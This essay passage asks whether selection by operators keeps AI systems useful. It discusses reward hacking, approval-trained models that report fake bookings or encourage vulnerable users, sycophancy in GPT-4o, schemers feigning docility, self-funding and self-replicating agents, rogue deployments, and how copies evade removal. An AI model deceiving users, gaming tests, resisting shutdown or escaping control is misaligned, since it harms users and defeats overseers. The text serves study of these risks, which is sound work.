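Revoking an agent's signature would stop the agent only if the computer running it checks for a valid one. A commercial cloud service could check, but a criminal's computer wouldn't, so these rules would probably do more to prevent accidental releases than malicious ones.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic require of themselves

Developers' safety policies already address some of these risks. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* focuses on three "Tracked Categories" of dangerous ability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. When OpenAI revised the framework in April 2025, it put "Autonomous Replication and Adaptation" on a separate list of research categories, which also includes nuclear and radiological risks. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains that these areas could cause severe harm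 but didn't yet meet the criteria for tracking, and that the company was still developing tests for them.

The tracked categories still cover part of the problem, because a system has to be good at hacking to copy itself onto other people's computers, and one that can improve itself has a source of variation. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) reported early evidence that a coming model, Astra, might reach the framework's "Critical" level for cybersecurity. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026), OpenAI was preparing another version of the framework and tightening restrictions on research systems after an unreleased model got into outside systems during internal tests.

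Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since 8 July, has main sections on recommendations for the whole industry, a safety roadmap, risk reports and governance. None is specifically about replication, so any rule on it has to come under one of these broader headings. The section on risk reports provides for external review, which could let outsiders ask about copying. Anthropic (2026) describes the policy as a voluntary framework.

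Each policy also binds only the company that wrote it, so neither applies to a hobbyist who downloads another developer's model and gives it the means to copy itself.

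## Whether selectors reward usefulness or its appearance

Control over copying keeps AI systems useful only if the people in control can tell which systems are useful. The owner of the shop with the monthly script sees the rating a customer gave an email agent, but not whether the agent solved the customer's problem. An agent that earns high ratings without solving problems will leave as many copies as one that earns the same ratings by solving them.

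### Weeds that pass for crops

Farmers have long had this problem with barnyard grass, a weed that people pull from rice fields by hand. They tend to miss the plants that look most like rice, so those plants set seed, and over many generations some barnyard grass has become very hard to tell from young rice. Biologists call this Vavilovian mimicry, after Nikolai Vavilov, a Russian botanist who studied how weeds had come to resemble crops.

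To be sown along with a crop, a weed only has to match it in whatever the farmer checks. Flax growers used to clean their seed by winnowing, using moving air to separate lighter seeds from heavier ones. Gold-of-pleasure, a weed, evolved seeds that blow about as far as flax seeds, so they stayed with the flax and the growers sowed them the next year.

Imitation can also benefit the farmer. Vavilov thought that rye began as a weed in wheat fields and came to have large seeds that stay on the stalk because farmers kept harvesting and resowing the plants most like wheat. People want those traits in a cereal, and rye became a crop in its own right in places too cold for wheat. If selectors check the traits that make something useful, an imitation has to become useful to pass.

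Suppose an operator compares two agents that book train tickets. The honest agent books the right ticket 80% of the time and admits its failures. The boastful agent books the right ticket 60% of the time and always reports success. If the operator discovers a quarter of the false reports, the boastful agent appears to succeed 90% of the time, and the operator keeps it. The honest agent would look better only if the operator discovered more than half of the false reports. An agent that booked no tickets at all would also look better than the honest one if it always reported success and the operator discovered fewer than a fifth of its false reports.

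In this example a less useful system replaces a useful one, which is evidence against the sufficiency claim. The scammer with a convincing email agent is a different case, because he gets exactly what he wants at other people's expense. One way to tell them apart is to ask whether the operator would still keep the system after learning everything it did. The owner of the boastful agent would probably get rid of it, while the scammer would keep his. Cases like the scammer's show only that operators don't want the same things as users or third parties.

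### Programs that learned to pass

Researchers in digital evolution breed programs by scoring them, copying the best ones and adding random changes. In *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), Joel Lehman and colleagues collect 32 anecdotes from more than 50 researchers about the results. They think the most common surprise is probably a gap between what researchers meant to select and what they selected.

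Several of the stories are about GenProg, which repairs faulty software by evolving new versions and counting how many tests each one passes. In one experiment the faulty program was supposed to sort numbers, and the tests checked that the output was in order. GenProg produced a version that always returned an empty list, which can't be out of order. In another experiment a program deleted the files that held the correct answers. Every program in the population then got full marks, so for a while there was no selection.

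These faults were easy to correct once somebody looked at the programs. Charles Ofria, a computer scientist, had more trouble with digital organisms, which are programs that copy themselves in a simulated world. He wanted to study how they cope with harmful mutations, so he tried to stop them from evolving to copy themselves faster. Whenever an organism mutated, his system paused, measured the mutant's copying rate in a separate test environment, and deleted the mutant if it copied itself faster than its parent did.

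Copying rates stayed level for a while and then began to rise again. Ofria found that the test environment always supplied the same inputs. The organisms had evolved to respond to those inputs by not copying, so they passed the test and then copied quickly in the main population.

Ofria changed the test so that its inputs varied as they did in the main population. This helped, but some organisms now performed the tasks that sped up their copying only some of the time, at random. An organism that performed them half the time had a 50% chance of passing the test. He finally succeeded by tracking copying rates in the main population and deleting any organism that would have copied itself faster than its ancestors.

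The organisms did not understand the test. They evolved to pass it because fast copying was an advantage outside the test and a disadvantage in it, and because conditions in the test differed in some way from their usual ones. Ofria would have deleted them if he had known how fast they copied outside the test, so he was selecting for the appearance of slow copying.

Lehman and colleagues collected these stories because they were surprising, so we can't use them to estimate how often selection goes wrong. Ofria could also measure the trait he cared about directly in the main population, which most AI operators can't do. An operator can count ratings or completed conversations, but it usually takes much more work to find out whether each answer was any good.

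### Training on approval

Developers can also train a language model on users' reactions, such as a thumbs-up in a chat app. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested this on a small model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with other language models playing the users. In each round, the simulated users rated the model's replies, and training made the model more likely to reply in the ways that had earned especially good ratings. For most of their results, Williams and colleagues used the version of the model with the highest ratings, as they think a developer would.

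In one setting, users asked the model to book something, such as a flight, but the booking tool always failed. Users couldn't see the failure, and tended to give bad ratings when the model told them about it. The model learned to report bookings it hadn't made, or to put users off, for example by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in this weather. In another setting, users told a therapy chatbot that they were tempted by things like drugs or violence, and it learned to encourage them because they rated encouragement highly. The original model had behaved well in both settings, but these behaviours appeared within a few rounds.

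An airline wouldn't want an agent that invents bookings, since its customers would arrive at the airport without tickets. Here, as with the boastful agent, training on approval replaced a more useful model with a less useful one. The therapy chatbot is a less clear case. A company that cares about its patients would withdraw it, but one that cares only about satisfied subscribers might not.

Williams and colleagues then made only some of the therapy chatbot's users vulnerable, meaning they would reward harmful encouragement. Even when only 2% were vulnerable, the model learned to identify them from descriptions in the conversation and encourage their bad habits, while giving everyone else sensible advice.

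Such a model is hard to catch with standard tests. Training on user approval often had no effect on scores for sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) or toxicity, even when all users were easy to exploit. With 2% vulnerable users, the scores did not differ from the original model's. A test that includes no vulnerable users will miss the problem however many questions it has. If 2% of users are vulnerable, an inspector who reads 100 random conversations from actual use has an 87% chance of seeing at least one with a vulnerable user, but usually only the developer can read those conversations.

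Williams and colleagues tried to remove the behaviour by using another language model to filter out harmful conversations before training. In the booking setting, this stopped the lies about successful bookings, but the model instead discouraged users from booking, which the filter was worse at detecting. Ofria's first test had a similar effect, since it removed only the fast copiers it could detect. Adding safety examples did little to reduce the harm, even when they made up as much as three quarters of the training data, but improved the model's scores on the standard tests.

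The experiment has obvious limits. Williams and colleagues designed the simulated users to reward bad behaviour, and they admit that one of their four settings is unrealistic. They found the same problem in a larger model, but at 27 billion parameters it is also small by today's standards. They did not test real users, but they cite a study from the same year by Wen and colleagues, in which training on human feedback led models to mislead the people who checked their answers to factual and coding questions.

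In a later study, from 2025, the computer scientist Myra Cheng and colleagues found that eleven leading models approved of users' actions 50% more often than other people did. They also ran two experiments with 1,604 participants, some of whom discussed a conflict from their own lives. People who received flattering answers became more convinced that they were right and less willing to make up with the other person. They also rated the answers higher, trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again.

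A flattering model may well be useful to its operator if people keep coming back to it. These findings are therefore better evidence that users' short-term preferences conflict with their longer-term interests than they are evidence against the sufficiency claim. They would be evidence against that claim if the operator wanted its users to get good advice and took high ratings as proof that they were getting it.

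### GPT-4o and its users

In late April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model flatter users so much that the company began withdrawing it within days. OpenAI later explained that it had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a training signal, which weakened the signals that had limited sycophancy. Users in its trials had liked the new version, although some expert testers had felt that something was slightly off.

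*the alignment problem is upstream of the model*, a forum post written with AI assistance, gives a harsher account, in which OpenAI's safety team flagged the flattery immediately and the company released the update anyway. The post is a weak source for what happened inside the company, but its report that test users came back more often matches OpenAI's account that the version did well with users.

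OpenAI reversed its decision when it understood what it had released, so it had chosen that version for how useful it appeared. For a few days, a worse version had replaced one that OpenAI considered better. This is evidence against the sufficiency claim, but the quick correction supports Boudry's view that companies retrain models when they discover a fault.

Faults that cause less outcry may last longer. *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (Lopez, 2025), a study of users who became deeply attached to AI characters, dates the sudden growth in such cases to the beginning of April. Lopez therefore blames an update of 27 March more than the later one that OpenAI withdrew. She infers this only from timing, and some users credited ChatGPT's ability to remember past chats, which was added on 10 April.

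By August, however, OpenAI wanted to replace GPT-4o, while some users wanted to keep it. Lopez reports that many people in the communities she followed grieved for the model as they would for a friend or lover. Because they protested, OpenAI let paying subscribers use it for another six months.

OpenAI's figure of 0.1% of users choosing the model each day probably understates how many would have liked to, because most people who use ChatGPT don't pay for it. But nobody had misled OpenAI about what it was keeping. For six months the company judged that keeping the model was worth the trouble, then decided it wasn't. The later part of the episode shows users and an operator wanting different things, so it doesn't affect the sufficiency claim.

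### Personas that users pass on

Users can also keep a character going after an operator drops it. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue in *The Persona Selection Model* that a language model learns to simulate many characters from its training text, and that later training brings out and refines one of them, the assistant. This would explain how pasted text can revive an old character in another company's model.

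A well-known example is Sydney, a character that emerged more or less by accident in Microsoft's Bing search in early 2023. Within weeks, Microsoft changed Bing so that users could no longer reach Sydney. By then people had posted its conversations online and journalists had written about it, and this material entered the training data of later models. Milička and Bednářová (2026), in *Sydney Telling Fables on AI and Humans*, asked twelve models to write children's stories, in some cases after telling them "You are Sydney".

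In one of these stories, Claude Sonnet 4.5 repeated nearly identical phrases, as the original Sydney did. Milička and Bednářová think a badly chosen setting in Bing probably caused the original habit. Newer models don't have this problem, so the habit seems to have passed through the training text. But this is one example from 4,536 stories, and they didn't measure how closely the new Sydneys resemble the old one. Sydney also appears only when somebody asks for it, so it is closer to a stored file than to a running system.

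The characters that Lopez describes spread more actively. She read hundreds, possibly thousands, of accounts, mostly on Reddit. In a typical case, a user reported that they had "awakened" a character in GPT-4o and then began to post on its behalf, often about spirals and consciousness. Many users shared "seeds", short prompts meant to produce similar characters in other people's chats. They also made "spores", longer records from which a particular character could be restored, sometimes in another company's model. Lopez tried a few seeds on the newer ChatGPT 5, and about half worked.

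This evidence is anecdotal. Lopez looked for accounts that fitted the pattern and had no comparison group, so she couldn't show how common the pattern was or how many people tried a seed and lost interest. She could read only what users chose to publish. She also decided for herself which cases were harmful, and described those characters as parasites.

One commenter objected that the comparison with parasites explains very little. People who believe that a conscious being needs their help will naturally pass on its messages. The commenter likened the parasite comparison to describing Christianity as a text that infects people and makes them build churches, without mentioning what Christians believe. Another reader replied that how something spreads can be worth studying whether or not its claims are true. The objector agreed, but pointed out that we can't predict which messages will spread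 without knowing why people share them.

The objector seems right about this, and the users' beliefs also help determine what kind of selection this is. A person decides to share each seed, so this isn't unattended copying. If users share a seed because they think it will wake a conscious being, they are selecting on how the character seems to them, and they would presumably stop if they changed their minds. But users are the ones who may be mistaken here. OpenAI, the operator, doesn't choose which characters they pass on, so these cases are poor evidence about what is useful to an operator.

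*Persona Parasitology*, a later essay, argues that the thing being copied is the pattern of text, and that the character is more like a symptom. A character could then be sincerely kind while the text behind it spreads in ways that harm people. The essay also predicts that the harm will depend on how the text spreads. Characters in long private relationships with users should become milder, because the users have to stay well enough to keep talking to them. Text that spreads through the training data of future models could be more harmful, because its spread depends on the user only until the user has posted it. The essay predicts that clearly different strains will appear, and says that it will be evidence against strong selection if the characters still look alike in late 2026.

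*Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) adds some experimental evidence. In its experiments, teams of six AI agents worked on a shared coding project. One agent was instructed to spread an idea, such as concern for whales or the supremacy of AI over humans, and at first could communicate only by private message. Another language model had improved these instructions over several generations by rewriting the ones that spread best. An agent counted as converted only if it clearly promoted the idea in its own memory file at the end.

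The idea of AI supremacy spread among agents based on DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen 3.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, but not among those based on Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 or GPT-5.4. Harmless ideas spread more widely. In some runs the agents abandoned the coding project, which no operator would want. A brief warning in an agent's instructions made that agent almost completely immune. Papadopoulos and colleagues call the risk real but currently limited.

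The instructions that spread best often mentioned consciousness, persistence and resonance, whatever idea they were meant to carry. Their language resembles that of the posts Lopez collected. This may mean that such language spreads well between language models, but the models could also have learned the association from the many similar posts online by then.

### Whether a system could feign docility

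None of these systems needed a plan to mislead anyone, and a system with such a plan might be harder to deal with. If an AI system understood its own situation and wanted to survive, it could work out that people keep docile systems and act docile until it no longer had to. Selection for docility would then favour systems that were good at pretending.

Boudry and Friederich suspect this argument is circular, because it assumes the selfishness that selection was supposed to explain. They set aside other ways a deceptive AI system could cause a catastrophe, because natural selection wouldn't be the cause.

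This is a good answer to the claim that evolution will make AI systems selfish, but it is less reassuring about what will happen, because a system that only pretends to be docile creates the same problem for its operator wherever its aims came from.

Ofria's organisms also show that a trait can evolve to stay hidden without any intent. Their faster copying built up over generations, and Ofria's first two attempts to select against it failed. Boudry and Friederich could fairly reply that the organisms copied themselves, so fast copying was bound to help them spread outside the test. When people decide which AI systems to copy, a hidden trait has to help a system get copied in some other way, for instance by raising its ratings after release. The thumbs-up data suggest that flattery does this, but it is harder to see how a hidden wish to avoid being switched off would.

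### Which motives training can favour

A system could also acquire selfish aims without any selection for selfishness in particular. The AI safety researcher Alex Mallen proposed a way to think about this in 2025, called the behavioural selection model. Training rewards what a model does, so we can ask which motives would lead it to act in ways that get those motives selected. *clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, a follow-up post, describes three main candidates:

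- Fitness-seekers want to be selected, or want something closely tied to it, such as a high score in training.
- Schemers want something else in the long run, and try to get selected because that will give them the power to achieve it.
- Kludges have a collection of habits and smaller aims that happened to do well in training, such as flattering users.

In the shop, any of these kinds of agent might write the same friendly emails and earn the same ratings. The owner would see a difference only if circumstances changed. If she gave the agents access to the ratings database, a fitness-seeker might change its own ratings, and a schemer might too if staying in use served its goals. A kludge would probably keep writing friendly emails.

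This gives Boudry and Friederich's critics a partial answer to the charge of circularity. A selfish system can get through training that doesn't favour selfish motives, as long as it scores as well as harmless systems. Suppose one in a hundred candidate models is a schemer, and all score equally well. By the Price equation, the covariance between scheming and fitness is zero, so selection leaves the share of schemers at one in a hundred however strict it is. A developer who keeps a single model has a 1% chance of keeping a schemer. But nobody knows what the starting share would be, and the Price equation provides no way to calculate it.

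Williams and colleagues let one of their therapy chatbots reason in private before it answered. In that reasoning, the chatbot almost always justified its harmful advice as good for the user, and only rarely gave an openly harmful reason. This looks more like a patchwork of learned habits than deliberate scheming, but Williams and colleagues caution that written reasoning may not reflect how a model reaches its answers.

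The follow-up post also says that the behavioural selection model leaves out reflection by AI systems themselves, which may be the main cause of their motives. It says motives will probably keep changing after release, especially once AI systems have better memory and can communicate better with each other, much as culture has shaped what people want. A developer can't test before release for a motive that the system acquires afterwards.

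## Whether a system can keep running when it serves nobody

Even a selector who is easy to fool has to look at a system occasionally. A system might also keep running because nobody looks at it, or because nobody who looks can stop it. In either case, it could persist without being useful to an operator, which would make the necessity claim false.

A system can keep running only if something covers its running costs and nobody removes it. The money could come from customers, a gift or a forgotten account. A system on a stolen machine needs no money of its own, because the machine's owner pays for the electricity.

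### Costs and income

An agent that does odd jobs online might cost $48 a day to run. (All the figures here are invented.) If it earns $60 a day, it saves $12 a day and can pay the $120 cost of setting up a copy every 10 days. If it earns only $40, it loses $8 a day, and a $400 reserve keeps it running for 50 days. An observer on day 30 would find it still running and would have to check its accounts to learn that it was going to fail.

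Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, analyse what it would take for an AI system to support itself in this way without continuing human involvement. On their account, it breaks even when

expected revenue ≥ model use + tools + servers + payment fees + failed attempts

The cost of failed attempts is easy to overlook. Suppose a job pays $5 and each attempt costs $2. An agent that succeeds half the time needs two attempts per job on average, so it makes $1 per job. An agent that succeeds a third of the time needs three, so it loses $1 per job. A small drop in reliability can therefore cause a self-supporting agent to gradually run out of money.

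Running costs matter just as much. Qu and colleagues cite a cost of about $1 an hour for one cheap model, MiniMax M2.5, under certain configurations. At $24 a day, half of what the odd-job agent pays, the version that earns $40 a day would make a profit of $16 instead of losing $8. But the figure comes from the model's developer, and Qu and colleagues warn that popular agent programs such as OpenClaw can be very expensive to run because they call the model so often.

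Qu and colleagues point out that an agent could be profitable only in a narrow line of work, or only in some periods, and use its savings to cover its costs in between. With $400 saved, the odd-job agent could run for eight days without any income.

### What agents have earned

Anthropic has let one of its models run a small shop, which sold things from a fridge. When the model worked alone, it gave discounts indiscriminately and handed out too many free items. Anthropic then added a second AI agent as chief executive. One of the chief executive's messages put revenue at $2,649.20, against a target of $15,000 for the quarter. (It also put the remaining gap at $12,287.25, which is $63.55 too little.)

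The same message banned prices with a margin below 50%. At a 50% margin, the shop would have made about $1,325 before paying for its own computing, enough to cover 55 days of computing at a dollar an hour. That is a reasonable sum for a shop run from a fridge, but the shop also had the support of a company that wanted the experiment to work.

Agents have done worse at freelance work. Qu and colleagues cite the Remote Labor Index, a test that approximates real freelance projects, on which the agent Manus succeeded 2.5% of the time. If every job paid $200, an agent with that success rate would earn an average of $5 per attempt, so it could break even if each attempt cost no more than $5. In practice, clients would leave bad reviews, and eventually nobody would hire it. But the 2.5% figure dates from 2025, and models have improved so much since then that it is a poor guide to what an agent could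 earn now.

Low-quality work can pay a little. Qu and colleagues mention a developer who reported in 2025 that his agent had earned about $200 in a week by writing and publishing more than 2,000 blog posts. That is about 10 cents a post, or $29 a day, which would cover an agent that costs a dollar an hour to run but not the odd-job agent, which costs $48 a day.

*Case File #0781*, an anonymous report, describes a company made up of 14 AI agents. The agents found opportunities, built at least 13 products and set prices without human involvement in daily decisions. After 781 rounds of work, they had no revenue and no users. The report attributes this largely to identity checks. Google's tools for website owners required human verification, and social networks required a phone number and an account with some history.

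This is weak evidence, because the report is anonymous and the products may simply have been bad. But identity checks are a plausible obstacle for any agent that has no person to vouch for it. An agent with money might get past them by paying people to help. Qu and colleagues note that a website called RentaHuman already lets agents hire people for tasks in the physical world.

Enterprise DNA's *The abandoned agent that's still alive and self-employed, five months later* repeats a claim that a Japanese research team gave six agents $600 each and no instructions, and that five ran out of money. The sixth, called Sami, was still running after five months, supposedly by fixing software for small rewards, bidding for jobs and selling books.

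At a dollar an hour, $600 lasts 25 days. To run for five months, Sami would have had to earn about $3,000 more, or $20 a day, which doesn't sound impossible. But the story's only source is a single thread on X, as Enterprise DNA warns. Even if it is true, one survivor out of six could have been lucky, like the last pairs of coin-tossers in Borel's example.

### Agents built to pay their own way

Some programmers have tried to build software that supports itself. *Self-Replicating and Self-Employed Smart Contract on Ethereum Blockchain* (2024) describes one such program, whose makers wanted an artificial agent that "lives for itself, not as a tool for humans". A blockchain is a shared record that thousands of computers keep synchronized, and a smart contract is a program stored on it. In 2022 the makers ran their program on a test network, where the currency has no real value, so the trial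 showed that the program worked but not that anybody would pay for it.

In December 2024, a team at the blockchain company Phala Network launched Spore.fun, which used real money. *Spore in the Wild* (Hu and Rong, 2025) followed it for four months. Each agent uses a language model and has its own wallet and X account. It first issues a meme coin, a cryptocurrency that people mostly buy as a joke or a gamble, and rents computing power with the proceeds. If its coins reach a total value of $500,000, it creates children with slightly different settings. If they don't within a set time, such as 14 days, it deletes itself.

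The total value is the latest price multiplied by the number of coins. If a billion coins exist and somebody pays a twentieth of a cent for one, the coins are worth $500,000 on paper, even if few people have bought any. A short burst of excitement can therefore qualify an agent to reproduce.

The original agent had 13 descendants over four more generations. By 18 May 2025 only the original was still running, with $114,072 in its wallet. If running it cost a dollar an hour, this would pay for 13 years without further income, although the actual cost may have been quite different.

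Hu and Rong found that hype influenced the agents' survival more than any trait in their original design. Traders called snipers bought up the coins of new agents at launch, leaving too little for anyone else, and the developers had to change the launch procedure twice to protect later generations. The developers could shut down any agent with a kill switch, and X could close an agent's account. The agents paid for their own computing, but they wouldn't have lasted as long without people looking after them.

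A gift partly funded an earlier chatbot, Terminal of Truths, which the AI researcher Andy Ayrey made as performance art. It posted absurd messages on X and persuaded the investor Marc Andreessen to give it $50,000 in Bitcoin, enough to keep a system running for more than five years at a dollar an hour. Andreessen got no service in return, except perhaps entertainment.

A more recent project, Automaton, is an open-source agent that pays for its own computing through a platform called Conway. Its creator, Sigil Wen, describes it as needing no human operator and gives its survival rule as "If it cannot pay, it stops existing." According to Blockworks' *Thursday links*, Wen's own agent had 42.17 USDC, a digital currency worth a dollar a unit, in its wallet. At a dollar an hour, that would last 42 hours, after which the agent would have to start a business or win bets.

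TBPN Digest's *Sigil Wen's Web 4.0* (2026) reports Wen's claim that thousands of agents were already running by themselves and using up $1,000 of server credit within minutes. This is a founder's account of his own product, and the spending doesn't show that the agents earn any money. Wen also wrote that he had bought more servers for Conway, so many of the agents probably depend on machines that he could switch off.

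No confirmed population of AI agents had yet sustained itself without people. Qu and colleagues wrote in April 2026 that fully self-sovereign agents did not exist, partly because running costs could still exceed what an agent earns. They added that most existing attempts depend on a single source of income, usually meme coins, so a change in one platform's rules can ruin them. The Spore.fun family, which came closer than most, shrank to one agent in less than five months.

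### Customers in place of an operator

Suppose the odd-job agent's owner loses interest, and the agent goes on earning $60 a day by translating documents for strangers. The necessity claim is then false as stated, because the agent keeps running without being useful to an operator. But it is still useful to its customers, and if its translations got worse, they would stop paying and it would run out of money. The hope that selection would keep AI systems useful mostly holds in this case, because the customers now decide whether the agent keeps running, as the operator once did.

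The agent may also remain useful to whoever launched it. Qu and colleagues describe several ways to divide the earnings. All the copies can share one wallet with the developer, who can then stop them by taking the money out. Or each copy can have its own wallet and pay the developer a share of its surplus. Qu and colleagues expect these arrangements to appear first, because developers profit from them. Developers could also let each copy keep everything it earns, perhaps as an experiment, and then the developer would not benefit from the agent.

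Income is weaker evidence of usefulness than the translator example suggests, because people also pay for other reasons. Someone who buys a meme coin usually hopes to resell it for more, and the agent behind the coin doesn't have to do anything for them. Fraud victims pay too, and Qu and colleagues warn that an agent that adapts to raise its revenue may drift into illegal work if that pays better, even if its developer meant it to do something harmless.

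As with the owner of the boastful booking agent, we can ask whether customers would still pay if they knew everything about the system. The translator's customers would, but a scam agent's victims would not, and their money keeps a system running that is useful only to itself. Buyers of meme coins often know exactly what they are buying, so they are gamblers rather than victims, but we can't infer from their gambling whether the agent does anything well.

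The customers could also be other AI agents. *AI Agent Economics* (2026) describes simulations in which agents needed energy to keep running. Without explicit economic instructions, they produced things, traded and gave each other temporary support. This suggests that AI systems could become useful to each other instead of to people.

In the real economy, such agents would still need to buy electricity and processors. Suppose two copies of the odd-job agent work only for each other, and each pays the other $60 a day. The payments cancel out, and the two agents together still owe $96 a day for their servers. Adding more agents to the circle doesn't help. As long as people own the power stations and data centres, some of the agents have to get money from people, honestly or dishonestly.

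### Owners who die or forget

An agent's owner may also die. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (Hu and Fangting, 2026), a work of speculative design, uses fiction to explore what would follow. In the story, an agent with its own wallet keeps trading after its owner dies, because a blockchain has no way to distinguish a dead owner from a sleeping one. The family has a death certificate and a court order but nobody to give them to.

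Hu and Fangting write that such an agent can't die and can only go bankrupt. It stops when its wallet is empty, but anyone who adds money can start it again, even decades later. This contradicts Wen's rule that an agent that can't pay stops existing. Who is right depends on whether the agent's files survive. If they do, the agent is only stored until somebody pays to run it, and that person will usually have a reason to want it running.

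They seem to exaggerate how hard it would be to stop the agent while it is running. A language model is far too big to run on a blockchain, so it runs on processors that somebody owns and can unplug. Some processors have a sealed area that hides an agent's data even from the machine's owner, but the owner can still cut the power. A wallet or a smart contract on a large blockchain is very difficult to delete. In 2016, stopping a single faulty contract on Ethereum took a disputed change to the whole network.

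An agent could respond by moving to another machine, if it still had money. Hu and Fangting suggest that people might prevent this by having companies freeze the digital currencies they issue and having other services refuse to deal with the agent. Qu and colleagues are right that no one can disable a cryptographic wallet itself, but it may be possible to freeze the money in it. Wen's agent kept its savings in USDC, which its issuer can freeze.

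Hu and Fangting also imagine a technical standard, dated 2035, that requires every agent to have a human owner and a named heir, and then look for ways to defeat it. A thief bribes witnesses to declare a living owner dead, and the system hands over the agents. Later, an agent inherits itself by buying a false human identity and naming it as heir, so its recorded owner doesn't exist. The story is fiction, but it is fair warning that a rule requiring every system to have an operator can't ensure that the system serves one.

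Owners more often forget a system than die and leave it running. Suppose a company spends $50 million a year on software, and an employee sets up an agent that costs $24 a day, then changes jobs. The agent costs $8,760 a year, less than 0.02% of the budget, and an accountant could easily miss it for years. A student paying the same amount would notice within a month. The necessity claim is therefore least reliable in large organisations, where a running cost can be tiny compared with the budget.

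But a forgotten agent rarely leaves copies, because the old payment covers one agent and nobody orders another. Neglect can explain why useless systems exist, but not why their number would grow, unless the forgotten agent can start copies itself and charge them to the same account.

### Running on other people's machines

Malware has often kept running after it stopped being useful even to the criminals behind it. Conficker, a worm that began infecting Windows computers in 2008, was still turning up on unprotected machines many years after its makers stopped using it. One version of PlugX, a spying program, kept spreading through USB sticks after its operators abandoned the server that controlled it.

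So software can keep running without being useful to anyone. The worms could do so partly because they cost their hosts so little. If a worm makes a computer use one extra watt, the owner pays less than $3 more a year and won't notice it on the bill. A language model that takes up a processor worth a dollar an hour costs its host $8,760 a year and slows down whatever else the machine was doing. The owners of such machines have a good reason to look for the cause, and there are far fewer of these machines than there were computers for Conficker to infect.

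AI systems could do what the worms did only if they could copy themselves. In 2025, the RepliBench tests found that a leading model had many of the separate skills needed to do this. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) showed that some models could complete the whole process against deliberately easy targets.

METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, had named this threat "rogue replication" in 2024, meaning that AI agents acquire resources and evade shutdown. At the time it was mostly a question about the future. According to Air and colleagues, leading models lacked some of the necessary abilities until recently.

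METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined whether AI agents already in use at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. The companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models. METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment, but not the means to make it highly robust against security measures and monitoring.

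An AI company is a convenient place for such a deployment because the agents wouldn't have to earn anything. The company already pays for a huge number of processors, and a few agents would account for a tiny part of the bill. They would still have to avoid detection by the people whose job is to watch for them.

METR openly describes some weaknesses in its assessment. A company could leave the project without anyone finding out, and METR left out some unflattering claims that it couldn't firmly support and that mattered little to its main conclusions. METR also expected rogue deployments to become substantially harder to stop in the months after its report, so its conclusion that such deployments could only be fragile is already several months out of date.

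### Staying ahead of removal

A single agent on a single machine is easy to remove once somebody finds it, but a lineage of copies can survive the loss of any one of them. Qu and colleagues say a lineage will persist if it produces new copies faster than people take them down.

Suppose each odd-job agent makes a copy every 10 days on average. The lineage will tend to grow if people find and remove each agent after an average of 20 days, but it will certainly die out if that average is 5 days.

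Even a lineage that tends to grow can die out early. If each agent is copied and removed at random, independently of the others and at the rates in the first case, a lineage that starts with one agent has a 50% chance of dying out, because all its agents may be removed while there are still only a few. With five agents at the start, the chance falls to about 3%. An accidental release of one agent is therefore much less likely to last than a deliberate release of many.

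The independence assumption favors the agents, because if all the copies call the same commercial model, its developer can cut them off at the same time, whether there are five or 5,000. The same is true if they all rent servers from one company. To avoid this, a lineage has to spread across several companies or run its own copy of an open-weight model, which needs better machines.

Qu and colleagues argue that agents could be spread over many providers and countries, so that control by large companies "affects prevalence, not existence". If so, people could keep such agents rare but not eliminate them. Keeping them rare would greatly limit the harm, but even a few useless survivors would refute the necessity claim.

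Removing some systems might also make the survivors harder to remove, so Müller and colleagues distrust partial control. In a passage that Boudry quotes, they compare partial control to antibiotics, which kill susceptible bacteria and leave the resistant ones to multiply.

Suppose there are 1,000 unauthorised copies, and ten of them are unusually hard to find. A search removes 99% of the ordinary copies but only 10% of the elusive ones. About ten ordinary copies and nine elusive ones are left, so the elusive share has risen from 1% to nearly half. A second such search leaves only about eight copies, almost all of them elusive.

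The search greatly reduced the number of copies, but the remaining ones were much harder to catch. If the eight survivors doubled every 10 days, there would be about 1,000 again after 70 days, and the old method would hardly work on them. The defenders would need a new method before then. Using several independent methods at once would help, because few copies could escape them all. Doctors treat tuberculosis with several drugs for the same reason.

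Resistance also requires some copies to be harder to find than others. If all 1,000 copies had been identical and equally easy to find, the search would have left about ten that were just as easy to find next time.

Boudry accepts the comparison with antibiotics and thinks feral AI systems would probably be very hard to eradicate. He notes that people have eradicated only one infectious disease, smallpox, after centuries of effort. But he expects defenders to catch up with feral AI as they have with computer viruses, some of which already alter their own code to avoid detection. He thinks a rogue AI could win permanently only if it improved itself too quickly for anyone to respond, which he finds very implausible.

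This is a reasonable answer to the fear of a catastrophe, but Boudry has conceded nearly everything on the necessity claim. If feral AI systems would be very hard to stamp out, then an AI system that has learned to spread can persist without being useful to an operator. It is still uncertain whether any system can learn to do so.

An agent that earns money from customers is harder to hide, because it has to advertise, keep an account in good standing and answer messages. If the odd-job agent hides by working less and its income falls from $60 a day to $45, it will start losing $3 a day and use up its $400 in savings in about four months, even if nobody catches it. An agent on a stolen machine has no customers, so staying quiet doesn't reduce its income. Efforts to remove unauthorised agents would therefore tend to first catch those that serve somebody, and leave more of those that serve nobody.

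## Whether selection among unattended copies can build new traits

A lineage of identical agents can spread widely without evolving. It can get better at persisting, or become less useful to people, only if its members develop differences that they pass on to their copies.

### Why exact copies don't evolve

Living things differ partly because cells make mistakes when they copy DNA. Boudry and Friederich note that a cell makes about one mistake for every 100,000 letters it copies, and that proofreading and repair correct most of these mistakes but not all. Computers make far fewer copying mistakes because they can check a finished copy against the original and repeat the transfer if the two differ.

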